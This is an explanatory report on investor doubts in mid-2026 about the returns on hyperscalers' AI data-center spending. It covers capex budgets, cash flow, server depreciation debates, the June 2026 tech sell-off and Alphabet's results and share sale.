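# Investor doubts in June 2026 about the returns on Big Tech's AI spending

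## What the technology giants are buying and how it is meant to pay

In June 2026 shares in the largest American technology companies fell sharply, as investors asked when the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) would produce revenue and profit. Most of that money comes from four hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram). Some analysts also count Oracle, a software and cloud company.

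These companies have been building data centers for two decades, but never at this rate. Money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips, as opposed to wages or electricity, is called capital spending, or capex. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the American fund manager Vanguard, shows hyperscale companies' yearly capex rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, with a consensus forecast of $777 billion for 2026.

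### Inside an AI data center

The companies want data centers for their compute, the processing capacity that trains AI models and runs them for users. The servers hold graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. High-bandwidth memory beside each GPU feeds it data, and networking chips join thousands of GPUs to work on a single model. A data center also has transformers, cooling equipment and often its own power supply. Haran Segram (2026) estimated in *The AI Trade the S&P 500 Didn't Own* that three-quarters of the four companies' capital spending goes to AI equipment of these kinds. The rest goes to older businesses, such as ordinary cloud storage or, at Amazon, warehouses.

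In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers, according to management remarks reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The split matters because a building can stand for decades, while a server has to earn back its price within a few years.

Some of the money goes to higher prices rather than extra capacity. Memory chips have become scarce, and Segram cited a forecast by the market researcher IDC that the average price of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, would rise from $3.76 to $9.71 per gigabyte. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its 2026 capital spending to higher component prices. A larger budget therefore does not always mean a larger data center, but the owner still has to earn back the extra cost.

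### Four routes to income

The most direct way to make money from a data center is to rent it out. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud pay for compute by use or under multi-year contracts. AI labs that develop leading models, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, are among the largest customers. Revenue closely follows capacity. Randyl Drummer, of the property-data company CoStar, reported that AWS grew 28% in the first quarter of 2026 as Amazon added data centers and did more business with those two labs. Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) that by the third quarter Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled in a year and Azure's had risen 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

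Long contracts create a backlog of signed business whose revenue the seller has not yet recorded. Company filings call this backlog remaining performance obligations. Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial backlog stood at $677 billion in October 2026. A backlog is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence than revenue, because the seller must still deliver the capacity and the customer must still be able to pay.

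A hyperscaler can also keep the compute and sell its own AI services, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant or Google's Gemini. It collects the whole price from the user but also bears the cost of every answer the model produces. That cost can be high. Meta's management described its Muse models as "very compute-intensive to run" in remarks that Fitzgerald quoted, and said it expected to improve their cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Profit from Muse therefore depends on Meta meeting that forecast as well as on customer demand.

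The third route is to improve products that already make money, above all advertising. Better models can match advertisements to people more closely or keep people on a service for longer. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, management reported that queries in AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, were three times as long as traditional ones, and that many led to a follow-up question. Longer sessions give Google more chances to show advertisements, but they may also replace the searches that carried advertisements before, a fear that Chittum found among Alphabet's investors in October. Outsiders struggle to settle this because the extra income is mixed with advertising revenue that the company would have earned anyway.

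Finally, the companies use AI to cut their own costs, for example in writing software. J.P. Morgan Asset Management attributes the rise in the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to "AI-led productivity gains" and cloud revenue. Companies don't report these savings separately, however, so investors have little evidence with which to check the claim. Renting out compute is the only way of earning a return for which published figures link new income at all closely to new data centers. This is why investors watch cloud growth so closely, and why Meta, which has no cloud business of comparable size, finds it hardest to justify its spending.

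### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

Companies publish forecasts of their own spending, called guidance, and revise them each quarter. On February 6, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the combined forecasts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion for the year. Each company's forecast was close to or above its total spending over the previous three years. By June 23, the total for the same four had reached "up to $720 billion," according to an Associated Press story, BNN Bloomberg's *AI stock slump raises questions for investors* (2026). A month later, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reported that analysts' estimates compiled by Bloomberg averaged $724 billion for the four in 2026 and nearly $950 billion in 2027.

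The latest total has hardly changed. After the October results, Fitzgerald put the four companies' combined guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion, of which they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by the same amount, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 total.

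The 2026 budgets grew by roughly a tenth between February and June and then leveled off, but expectations for 2027 kept rising. Amazon's management expects to spend "meaningfully more" that year, Alphabet's forecasts a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars. Higher totals usually include more companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports totals of $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 from the research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

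Yearly budgets also leave out what the companies have promised to pay later. At the end of October, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*, 2026). Some of these obligations run for decades, so the total is not comparable with a single year's capex, but it does limit how quickly the companies could cut spending if demand fell short of their expectations.

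### Cash at once, profit over years

Investors judge this spending by its effect on both cash flow and profit, which can look very different for the same purchase. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs but before capital spending. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, and it can be used to pay dividends, buy back shares or repay debt. A server's full price reduces free cash flow when the company pays for it, but accountants spread that price over the server's expected useful life when they calculate profit. The yearly share is called depreciation.

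If a company pays $6 billion for servers that it expects to use for six years, its free cash flow falls by the full $6 billion in the first year, while depreciation lowers its profit by $1 billion in each of the six years. If it buys another $6 billion of servers every year, annual depreciation rises by $1 billion a year and matches the spending only in the sixth year. While budgets are growing quickly, the depreciation deducted from reported profit therefore comes mainly from the smaller purchases of earlier years.

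Unfinished projects widen the gap because depreciation begins only when an asset enters service. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) put the hyperscalers' assets still under construction at more than $100 billion. Leases also complicate the cash figures. The research organization Epoch AI explains that a finance lease works much like buying on credit: it commits a company to years of payments but takes little cash at signing. Some published capex figures include these leases and others count only cash, which is one reason two accurate reports of the same quarter can differ by billions.

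Bank of America estimated that the hyperscalers' capital spending rose from about 70% of operating cash flow in 2025 to nearly 100% in 2026, as Cingari reported in *Why has Wall Street fallen out of love with the 'Magnificent Seven'?* (2026). Goldman Sachs had estimated about 92% in February, when the budgets were smaller, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. The actual share has been slightly higher than both estimates. Ehsan reported that in the first nine months of 2026 the four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion, or about 103% of their $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Their combined free cash flow went from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion. Capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in records that begin in 2011.

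Whether Oracle is included and which months are counted both affect that result. Fitzgerald left out Oracle and counted the twelve months to September, including the last quarter of 2025. He found that the other four companies had positive free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70% from the year before.

The companies' operating cash flow was a record, but their spending grew faster. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found operating cash flow growing about 23% a year and cash capital spending about 70%. It calculated that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, which it did. Epoch AI describes this as a simple extrapolation that does not model any extra cash the new data centers might bring in. Longer-range forecasts also show spending growing faster than cash flow.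 According to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026), the five companies' capital spending will rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion, or $1.57 of new spending for each new dollar of cash.

A company with a cash shortfall has to draw on its reserves, borrow or sell new shares. It can still be profitable, and Epoch AI notes that all five companies are. Even on Wall Street, people disagree about whether the shortfall should worry shareholders. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told clients that investors care "so much more about EPS [earnings per share] than FCF [free cash flow]". If he is right, the 2026 budgets have yet to have their largest effect on share prices, because most of the depreciation will reduce earnings in 2027 and later.

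### How much revenue would justify one year's spending

A rough calculation with hypothetical figures shows what the data centers have to earn. Of a $720 billion outlay, 60% ($432 billion) goes to servers that last six years and 40% ($288 billion) to buildings that last twenty. Depreciation is then $72 billion a year on the servers and $14.4 billion on the buildings. Investors also want a return, since they could have put the money elsewhere, and 10% of the outlay is another $72 billion a year. To cover both depreciation and that return, the data centers would have to earn $158.4 billion a year.

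Revenue must also cover electricity, staff and maintenance. If these running costs take 30% of revenue, the companies need $158.4 billion divided by 0.7, or about $226 billion a year. If the servers last only four years, their depreciation rises to $108 billion and the revenue needed rises to about $278 billion. All of this must be on top of what the companies would have earned without the investment, although savings on internal costs would also count.

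The result equals about 31 cents of revenue a year for every dollar spent, and it covers only 2026 spending. If the companies spend $950 billion in 2027, they would need nearly $300 billion more in annual revenue under the same assumptions.

Several of the assumptions are debatable. Charging 10% on the whole outlay every year is strict, because investors gradually recover their money through depreciation. If they earn 10% only on what they have not yet recovered, the requirement drops to about $190 billion with six-year servers and $243 billion with four-year ones. Counting only the three-quarters of spending that Segram assigns to AI would lower the original $226 billion to about $170 billion. Using Alphabet's split of 65% servers and 35% buildings would raise the $226 billion only to $232 billion, and assuming that buildings last forty years instead of twenty would cut the requirement by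 just $10 billion.

A chart in Bank of America Institute's *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026) shows the hyperscalers earning a return on invested capital above their cost of capital. The data end in 2025, before most of the current spending had begun to reduce profits, so they reflect the companies' existing businesses better than the AI business they are building.

### How long an AI server lasts

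Of the assumptions that affect depreciation, the life of the servers has by far the largest effect, and the companies' estimates differ. Alphabet's management estimates six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to forty for data centers. Microsoft raised its estimate for servers from four years to six in 2022, and Oracle from four to five in 2023, according to the Bloomberg report *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (The Star, 2025). In January 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, according to a filing reproduced in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* by Hudson Labs, a financial research company. Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years the same month. According to figures collected by Hudson Labs, Amazon's change reduced its net income that year by about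 $1.0 billion, while Meta's added $2.59 billion.

Putting these lives into the illustrative calculation gives the following, with everything else unchanged.

| Server life | Where the figure comes from | Server depreciation a year | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Alphabet; Microsoft since 2022 | $72 billion | $226 billion |
| 5.5 years | Meta since 2025 | $79 billion | $236 billion |
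| 5 years | Oracle from 2023; some Amazon servers since 2025 | $86 billion | $247 billion |
| 4 years | Microsoft before 2022; Oracle before 2023 | $108 billion | $278 billion |
| 3 years | Upper end of Michael Burry's estimate | $144 billion | $329 billion |

Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, publicly challenged this accounting in November 2025. He argued that the cloud companies replace such hardware every two to three years, and that spreading the cost over longer periods would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that, by his estimate, this would inflate Oracle's reported profit by 26.9%. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they have observed how long the chips stay in use. Nvidia has an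 interest in saying so, since buyers pay more readily for chips that last.

Burry also called stretching useful lives a common form of fraud. National Law Review disputes the word "fraud" because American accounting rules treat a useful life as management's estimate. Auditors must be able to test that estimate, and it may properly differ between companies with similar machines. The rules also allow a company to write off more in the early years if its equipment loses value fastest then, but the hyperscalers generally choose equal yearly charges.

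Much of the disagreement comes from using "life" to mean both how long a chip works and how long it is worth owning. A chip may run for six years but stop being worth owning after three. In an analysis described by Fortune (2026), a critic named Brightman argued that an asset's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital, and that AI hardware reaches that point well before the five or six years in the companies' books. By comparison, steel mills and railroad tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years. On this view, AI hardware loses its value early because newer chips do the same work for less, which lowers the price customers will pay for work done on older ones.

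Resale prices are the closest thing to neutral evidence, but they are inconclusive. By its third year, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has sold for less than half the price of a new one, according to National Law Review. Depreciating a chip evenly over six years leaves half its cost on the books after three. The resale price is therefore lower than the schedule implies, though still well above zero. The size of the gap depends on how far the price of new chips has fallen. Nvidia's evidence from actual use is also inconclusive, because while demand for compute exceeds supply, customers will rent old chips when they cannot get new ones. The six-year estimate can be properly tested only once supply catches up.

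## The June 2026 sell-off and the question NPR reported

Technology shares entered June near record prices. Morningstar's worldwide index of AI companies had gained roughly 45% in April and May, according to Morningstar's *After the Latest AI Stock Rally, Investors Face a Reality Check* (2026). The S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen for nine weeks in a row. Technology shares then fell in the first ten days of June, partly recovered, and fell again in the last ten.

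News reports often call two indexes "the Nasdaq". The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange. The Nasdaq 100 covers a hundred of the largest companies outside finance, so it depends more on a few large technology companies. On June 23, for example, the Composite fell 2.2% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.3%.

### The first wave

Broadcom, which designs chips for AI data centers, published its quarterly earnings late on Wednesday, June 3, with a forecast of AI chip demand that disappointed investors. Its shares fell more than 12.5% the next day, and other chip shares fell too, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed amid tech pullback* (2026). Nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors still rose that Thursday, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies in which technology counts for less, gained 1.73%. The Nasdaq Composite lost only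 0.09%.

On Friday the Labor Department reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, about twice what economists expected. A strong job market leaves the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, freer to raise interest rates to fight inflation. Chip shares plunged. The Nasdaq Composite closed 4.2% lower, its worst day in percentage terms since April 10, 2025, and its loss of 1,121 points was the largest on record (Adinolfi, 2026, *S&P 500 sees $1.8 trillion wipeout, Nasdaq tallies biggest point drop*). The percentage is the better guide, because the same percentage fall equals more points when an index is higher. The S&P 500 lost 2.6%. Micron, Intel and Nvidia were among the companies that led the decline, while Meta, Amazon and Microsoft fell less (Ma, 2026, *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath*).

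The selling reached Seoul on Monday, June 8. South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, fell nearly 9% during the morning, and the exchange briefly halted trading, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares down over 6% late Monday morning on tech slump* (2026). American chip shares tumbled again on Tuesday. The S&P 500 was up 1% early in the day, down 2.3% around midday and down 0.9% by 2 p.m., when the Composite was down 1.7%, the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Another sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

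Prices then recovered much of the lost ground. According to figures in RTTNews' *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Shows Another Significant Move To The Downside* (2026), the Nasdaq Composite closed at about 26,167 on June 22. That was some 450 points above its June 5 close, despite a 1.3% fall that day.

### The second wave

That loss on Monday, June 22, came mainly from the companies that spend the most on AI. Alphabet and Amazon each fell about 5%. Alphabet's drop followed news that it was losing AI researchers to competitors. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had begun trading on June 12, dropped 16%. Nvidia also fell, but the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip shares, rose to a record close.

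On Tuesday the selling spread to chipmakers generally. The Kospi closed 9.99% lower, and the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix each fell more than 12%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026). Hours later in New York, the Philadelphia index fell 7.6% from the record it had set the day before, and Micron, the American memory-chip maker, lost 13.2%. The Dow fell only 0.1%.

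The big spenders' shares fell again on Wednesday. Microsoft lost 2.3% and Oracle 4.6%, enough to pull the S&P 500 down by 0.1% although nearly two in three of its shares rose, according to AP's *US stocks end mixed, weighed down by more losses for tech giants* (2026). Micron then reported quarterly earnings per share nearly fifteen times those of a year earlier. Even so, by Friday, June 26, the Composite had lost 4.6% in five days and about 6.2% since the start of June, according to Dow Jones' *Tech Stocks Just Had One of Their Worst Weeks in a Year* (2026).

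Stocks recovered part of these losses late in the month. On June 30 the Composite gained 1.5% and the S&P 500 0.8%, though the S&P 500 still ended the month down after two very strong ones. The Dow finished June at a record, according to AP's *US stocks rise and trim their losses for June* (2026).

### What the largest companies lost

Much of the coverage concerned the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Cingari, writing for Euronews, gave one set of figures for their June losses, and Quartz (2026) gave a conflicting set, which Benzinga attributed to the business channel CNBC. Both sets can be checked against AP's closing figures for June 30 and Axios' *How the Mag 7 became the Lag 7* (2026), whose figures run to June 29.

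| Company | Cingari | Quartz, from CNBC | Other outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 17% | 20% | 17.2% (AP, June 30) |
| Amazon | about 12% | about 8% | 11.2% (Axios, June 29) |
| Meta | about 11% | – | 11% (Axios, June 29) |
| Apple | – | about 8% | 9.7% (Axios, June 29) |
| Nvidia | over 5% | about 13% | – |
| Alphabet | nearly 6% | – | – |
| Oracle (not one of the seven) | about 35% | – | 35.1% (AP, June 30) |

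Cingari's figures match those from other outlets wherever they can be compared. CNBC published its figures shortly before the month ended, which could explain the gap for Microsoft, whose shares rose in the last days of June. The timing cannot explain the gap for Amazon, whose loss was already larger than 8% as of June 29. It also doesn't easily explain the gap for Nvidia. AP reported that Nvidia gained 2.6% on June 30, so for a 13% loss as of June 26 to shrink to about 5%, the shares would also have had to rise more than 6% on June 29. Cingari's lower figure for Nvidia is therefore more likely to be right, though it has less support than the figure for Microsoft.

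A reasonable estimate of the group's total loss for the full month is $2.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion. Cingari put it at about $2.3 trillion. *Magnificent Seven lost a combined US$2.2T in market value in June* (Hemmadi, 2026) took a slightly lower total from the Financial Times on June 30. Dow Jones's higher figure of nearly $2.8 trillion covered only the period up to June 26, before the late recovery.

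### The question NPR reported

On June 23, the day Micron fell 13%, John Ruwitch of the American public broadcaster NPR reported in *Is AI 'one big bubble'?* (2026) that the sell-off was starting to reflect doubts about whether the AI spending boom was worth it. His main example was Micron, whose shares had risen close to 800% in a year on demand from AI data centers for memory chips. Investors were nervous about Micron's coming results because those might show whether the demand would last.

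Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told NPR that the market kept swinging between two stories. In one, AI raises productivity and all the companies involved win. In the other, the spending never earns an adequate return and "this is all one big bubble". Neither story separates strong companies from weak ones, so an investor who switches stories will buy or sell the whole group. That would help explain why the shares moved together and so sharply, though it doesn't show which story is correct.

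Mark Vena, chief executive of SmartTech Research, said investors were asking, "Are we going to start to see returns?" The question is partly about timing, since a data center might eventually pay for itself and still disappoint shareholders who expected the money sooner. Ruwitch added that OpenAI and Anthropic, both considering very large share offerings, were now earning revenue, but that it was still unclear whether their business would be profitable in the long term.

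Ruwitch cited Stanford University's AI Index Report, which put corporate investment in AI worldwide at more than $580 billion in the past year, on top of a total of over $1 trillion in the four years before. This is a different measure from the hyperscalers' capital spending, which was $416 billion in 2025. Past editions of the index counted money that went into AI companies through private funding rounds, acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings. Amazon buying a stake in Anthropic would therefore be corporate investment in this sense, while its server purchases are capital spending.

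Adding the two together would count some money twice. Suppose investors put $1 billion into an AI lab, the lab uses it to rent compute from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on servers. The same billion appears once as investment in the lab and again as capital spending. The Stanford figures measure how much money was going into AI companies, not whether the hyperscalers' data centers were earning enough.

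NPR returned to the subject on July 30, after Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had reported strong quarterly earnings and higher capital spending, but chip shares had fallen over the previous month. In *Wall Street is growing increasingly uneasy at the AI investment bubble* (Ruwitch, 2026), Luria said that investors were overreacting to every piece of news because their one question was "is the data center build-out almost over". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told analysts the day before that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand".

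Luria's July question matters differently to shareholders of the chipmakers and the hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers stopped building, Micron and Nvidia would lose their most important customers, while the hyperscalers would soon have more free cash. Vena's question about returns concerns the hyperscalers first, and the chipmakers only if poor returns lead their customers to cut back.

Ruwitch also described new worries about Chinese competition. Some observers had concluded from Kimi K3, a free Chinese model, that the American lead was shrinking and that users might not need to pay for an excellent model. The Information and Reuters had reported that a Chinese company was making an advanced chip-manufacturing machine that China had lacked, but NPR had not confirmed the reports. Asked whether investors should be nervous, Ruwitch answered, "I don't think we really know". A fund of chip shares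 was still up about 50% for the year. The program's host disclosed that Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft support NPR financially.

### Competing explanations

Doubt about AI was only one of the reasons analysts gave for the June fall. The best evidence that it contributed comes from June 4, when investors had seen Broadcom's forecast but not yet the jobs report. Chip shares fell that day while most other shares rose, which a general worry about the economy or interest rates would be unlikely to cause. The forecast, though, raised doubts about future orders for AI chips. It gave investors no new information about how much Microsoft or Amazon was earning from the chips already installed.

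Interest rates clearly mattered on June 5. When rates rise, investors value distant profits less, and much of the profit they expect from AI lies years ahead. Ma reported that the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 0.055 percentage points that day. If a company's profits lie 30 years ahead on average, raising the rate used to value them by that much would lower its share price by about 1.65% (30 × 0.055%). The Composite fell 4.2%, which suggests that rates alone were too small a cause, although this estimate leaves out any general loss of appetite for risk. Axios' *Tech stocks tumble again* pointed out that bond yields were not surging on June 9, so rates don't explain that day's fall either.

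Many investors had large gains to protect. Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, said the June 5 fall was "more driven by positioning rather than fundamentals" in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026), meaning that investors had bought so many chip shares that a modest disappointment was enough to make them sell. Bank of America had advised clients to "take profits" before the early-June fall, Fortune reported. Axios suggested that some fund managers might have been selling their best performers on June 9 to raise cash for SpaceX's coming share offering. The second wave fits the same explanation, because chip shares had closed at a record the day before they fell 7.6%. Brock Weimer of the brokerage Edward Jones saw "no clear catalyst" on June 23 and thought profit-taking was the likely reason, according to an AP story published by Newsday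 (2026).

Profit-taking explains the big spenders' losses less well. By June 26 the Magnificent Seven were down 3.1% on average for the year, according to Axios, and most of them had fallen between 5% and 20% in June. Their earlier gains in 2026 were therefore small compared with those of Micron or Sandisk, a data-storage chipmaker whose shares had risen more than 700%.

Even taking profits on chipmakers' shares can reflect doubt about AI spending. A share's price-to-earnings ratio, its price divided by yearly profit per share, is a common measure of how expensive it is. Newsday's story put Sandisk's ratio at 68, compared with about 25 for the S&P 500. But analysts expected Sandisk's earnings per share to rise from $29.16 to $188.05 within a year, and on that forecast the ratio was only about 11. Whether the shares were cheap or very expensive depended on whether the hyperscalers kept buying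 storage at high prices. An investor who sold because Sandisk looked too expensive was therefore also betting against that forecast.

Analysts disagreed about how likely such a reversal was. Philip Straehl, chief investment officer at Morningstar Wealth, argued in the week before the second wave that the rush to build could lead to oversupply. More data centers would push down the price of compute and hurt returns, and companies would then cut their spending, with chipmakers especially exposed. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence took the opposite view, saying in Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* that demand for AI compute exceeded supply at least five or even ten times over, and that cheaper compute would help the hyperscalers because they spend so much on it. Singh is right about the equipment they buy, but the hyperscalers also rent compute out, and a lower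 price would reduce that income, as Straehl feared. Straehl's argument also concerned a future surplus, so a shortage in June was no evidence against it.

Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote that the trading halt in Seoul on June 23 had set the stage for the American selling. But Korean investors were themselves reacting to losses in New York. Yonhap's *Seoul stocks sharply down late Tuesday morning on tech slide* (2026) linked that morning's losses to the previous night's fall in American technology shares, and Xinhua also listed worries about the cost of AI infrastructure in the United States. Korean shares had likewise fallen on June 8 in response to the American fall of June 5. Korean trading probably made the losses larger. The Kospi had nearly doubled in 2026, so investors there had large gains to lock in. The selling on June 23 spread well beyond chips, with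 the carmaker Hyundai Motor losing 12%. Ruwitch described American nervousness spreading to Asia in June and Korean losses spreading to the United States in July.

Some of the selling on June 22 had still narrower causes. Besides the news about Alphabet and SpaceX, FXEmpire pointed to a scheduled change in the weights of the companies in the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track the index have to buy and sell shares to match the new weights, regardless of their managers' views on AI.

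A single day's prices cannot show how much each of these causes mattered, because all of them would have pushed down the same shares. On June 23 a fund manager might have sold Micron out of doubt about data centers, to protect a gain of several hundred percent, to cover losses in Seoul, or out of worry about the company's results. Many sellers probably had more than one reason.

A whole month gives a better comparison than a single day because some of the one-day influences fade and differences between companies become clearer. Oracle and Microsoft, both spending heavily on AI, had the largest losses among the companies in the table, while the Dow reached a record. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS concluded that shareholders were putting more pressure on companies to justify their AI spending. But losses did not closely match spending, and investors evidently did not judge every company with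 a large AI budget the same way. Apple, which is not a hyperscaler, lost 9.7% by June 29. Alphabet lost nearly 6% over the month, despite planning to spend as much as $190 billion in 2026 and announcing an $80 billion share sale to help pay for it.

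## Alphabet: fast cloud growth and negative free cash flow

Alphabet's shares fell less in June than those of most of the other big spenders, but in October they had their worst day since the company went public. Between those months, its cloud business grew faster every quarter while its free cash flow turned negative. In July, investors objected mainly to a bigger budget, and in October mainly to slower growth at Google Search. The two complaints are connected because advertising still brings in most of the profit that pays for the data centers.

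### Plans and results before June

In February, Alphabet forecast 2026 capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*. On April 29, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi raised the range to $180 billion to $190 billion. She said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the extra $5 billion covered investment connected with Intersect, a developer of energy and data-center projects that Alphabet had bought in March. She also expected 2027 spending to "significantly increase".

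The results that day gave Alphabet good reason to spend more. Cloud revenue grew 63% to $20.0 billion, more than twice as fast as revenue at AWS, which is a larger business. Google Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation, rose from 17.8% to 32.9% in a year, which weakened a common argument that AI work earns thin margins. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told analysts that cloud revenue would have been higher if Alphabet had enough compute to meet demand.

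The backlog nearly doubled in three months, from $240 billion to $462 billion. Some of the increase came from Google's new business of selling tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs, to customers who install them in their own data centers. Ashkenazi expected just over half of the backlog to become revenue within two years. Alphabet's operating cash flow of $45.8 billion also still covered its $35.7 billion of capital spending, leaving $10.1 billion.

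### Why a profitable company sold new shares

In June Alphabet nevertheless sold stock to raise money, with reported amounts ranging from $80 billion to $85 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, put the total at $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet had taken in only $49.6 billion from common and preferred stock by the end of June, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Some of the difference is probably due to the plan's gradual sales at the market price, which were meant to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

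Selling new shares dilutes existing holders because the same profit is divided among more shares. If Alphabet is worth $4 trillion, roughly its value in late October, selling $84.8 billion of stock at that price increases the number of shares by about 2.1%, so an investor who owned 1% of the company would then own about 0.98%. That investor is no poorer on the day of the sale, because the company receives the buyers' cash, but loses out later if Alphabet earns too little with it.

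Alphabet's operating income in the second quarter was equivalent to about $163 billion a year, or 4% of $4 trillion. The money raised by selling shares would therefore have to earn about 4% a year before tax to keep profit per share from falling. Borrowing would probably have cost more at first. Ten-year American government bonds yielded 4.94% in late October, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), and companies usually pay more than the government. But interest on a fixed-rate bond stays the same, while new shareholders take part in all later growth, so selling shares will have cost more than borrowing if the data centers succeed.

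Alphabet's net income of $112.1 billion for the second quarter included a $98 billion gain on investments, which Ortutay (2026), in *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*, linked to the company's stake in SpaceX. Most of that gain came from shares that had risen in value but that Alphabet had not sold, so much of its reported profit was not money it could spend.

Ashkenazi told analysts in July that Alphabet pays for investment first from operating cash flow, then from debt. Its debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year, and the company issued stock to keep its balance sheet strong. It had no plans to issue more stock apart from the gradual sales.

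At the end of June, Alphabet had about $155 billion in cash and securities, plus another $87 billion in marketable shares, so it was not short of money. The stock sale was probably preparation for much larger bills in 2027 and later. That is a prudent reason to raise money, but the sale also showed shareholders that management did not expect operating cash flow and comfortable levels of debt to cover those bills.

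### Staff losses and the fall of June 22

Alphabet's shares fell 5% on June 22 after researchers left Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Such departures matter to investors because Google Cloud sells access to Google's Gemini models as well as renting out compute. If the models fall behind, customers can take their work elsewhere, and Google loses income that some of its data centers were built to earn.

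Pichai lent some support to this worry in July when he acknowledged that Google needed to improve at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. He said the company would need Gemini 4, a larger model then in training, to compete with the best models.

Still, departures from Google cannot explain why Amazon fell by about as much on the same day. The 16% drop in SpaceX doesn't explain much of Alphabet's loss either, since even a $100 billion stake would have lost only $16 billion, about 0.4% of Alphabet's value. Investors were probably selling the big spenders generally, and this probably caused much of the fall. Google Cloud's growth then accelerated in both of the next two quarters, so the departures had no visible effect on sales, although losing a researcher would affect a future model before it affected revenue.

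### July: good sales and a larger budget

Alphabet's second-quarter results, released on July 22, beat expectations in most respects, but the shares fell about 7%. Revenue rose 24% to $119.8 billion, and Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud grew 82%. The backlog reached $514 billion. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, found revenue 2.2% above analysts' forecasts, cloud revenue 10% above and cloud operating profit 26% above.

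One reason was that Alphabet's capital spending of $44.9 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $39.1 billion, leaving a deficit of $5.9 billion (calculated from unrounded figures). The deficit came partly from higher capital spending and partly from a $6.7 billion fall in operating cash flow since the first quarter. Alphabet was spending cash to build TPU systems before delivering them, and Ashkenazi expected most of the revenue from existing TPU orders in 2027.

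The budget was a bigger surprise. Ashkenazi raised the 2026 range to $195 billion to $205 billion, when analysts had expected $187.8 billion, mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner than planned. Total spending across 2026 and 2027 was evidently rising too, because Ashkenazi still expected a significant increase in 2027, even though faster delivery can move equipment purchases from that year into 2026.

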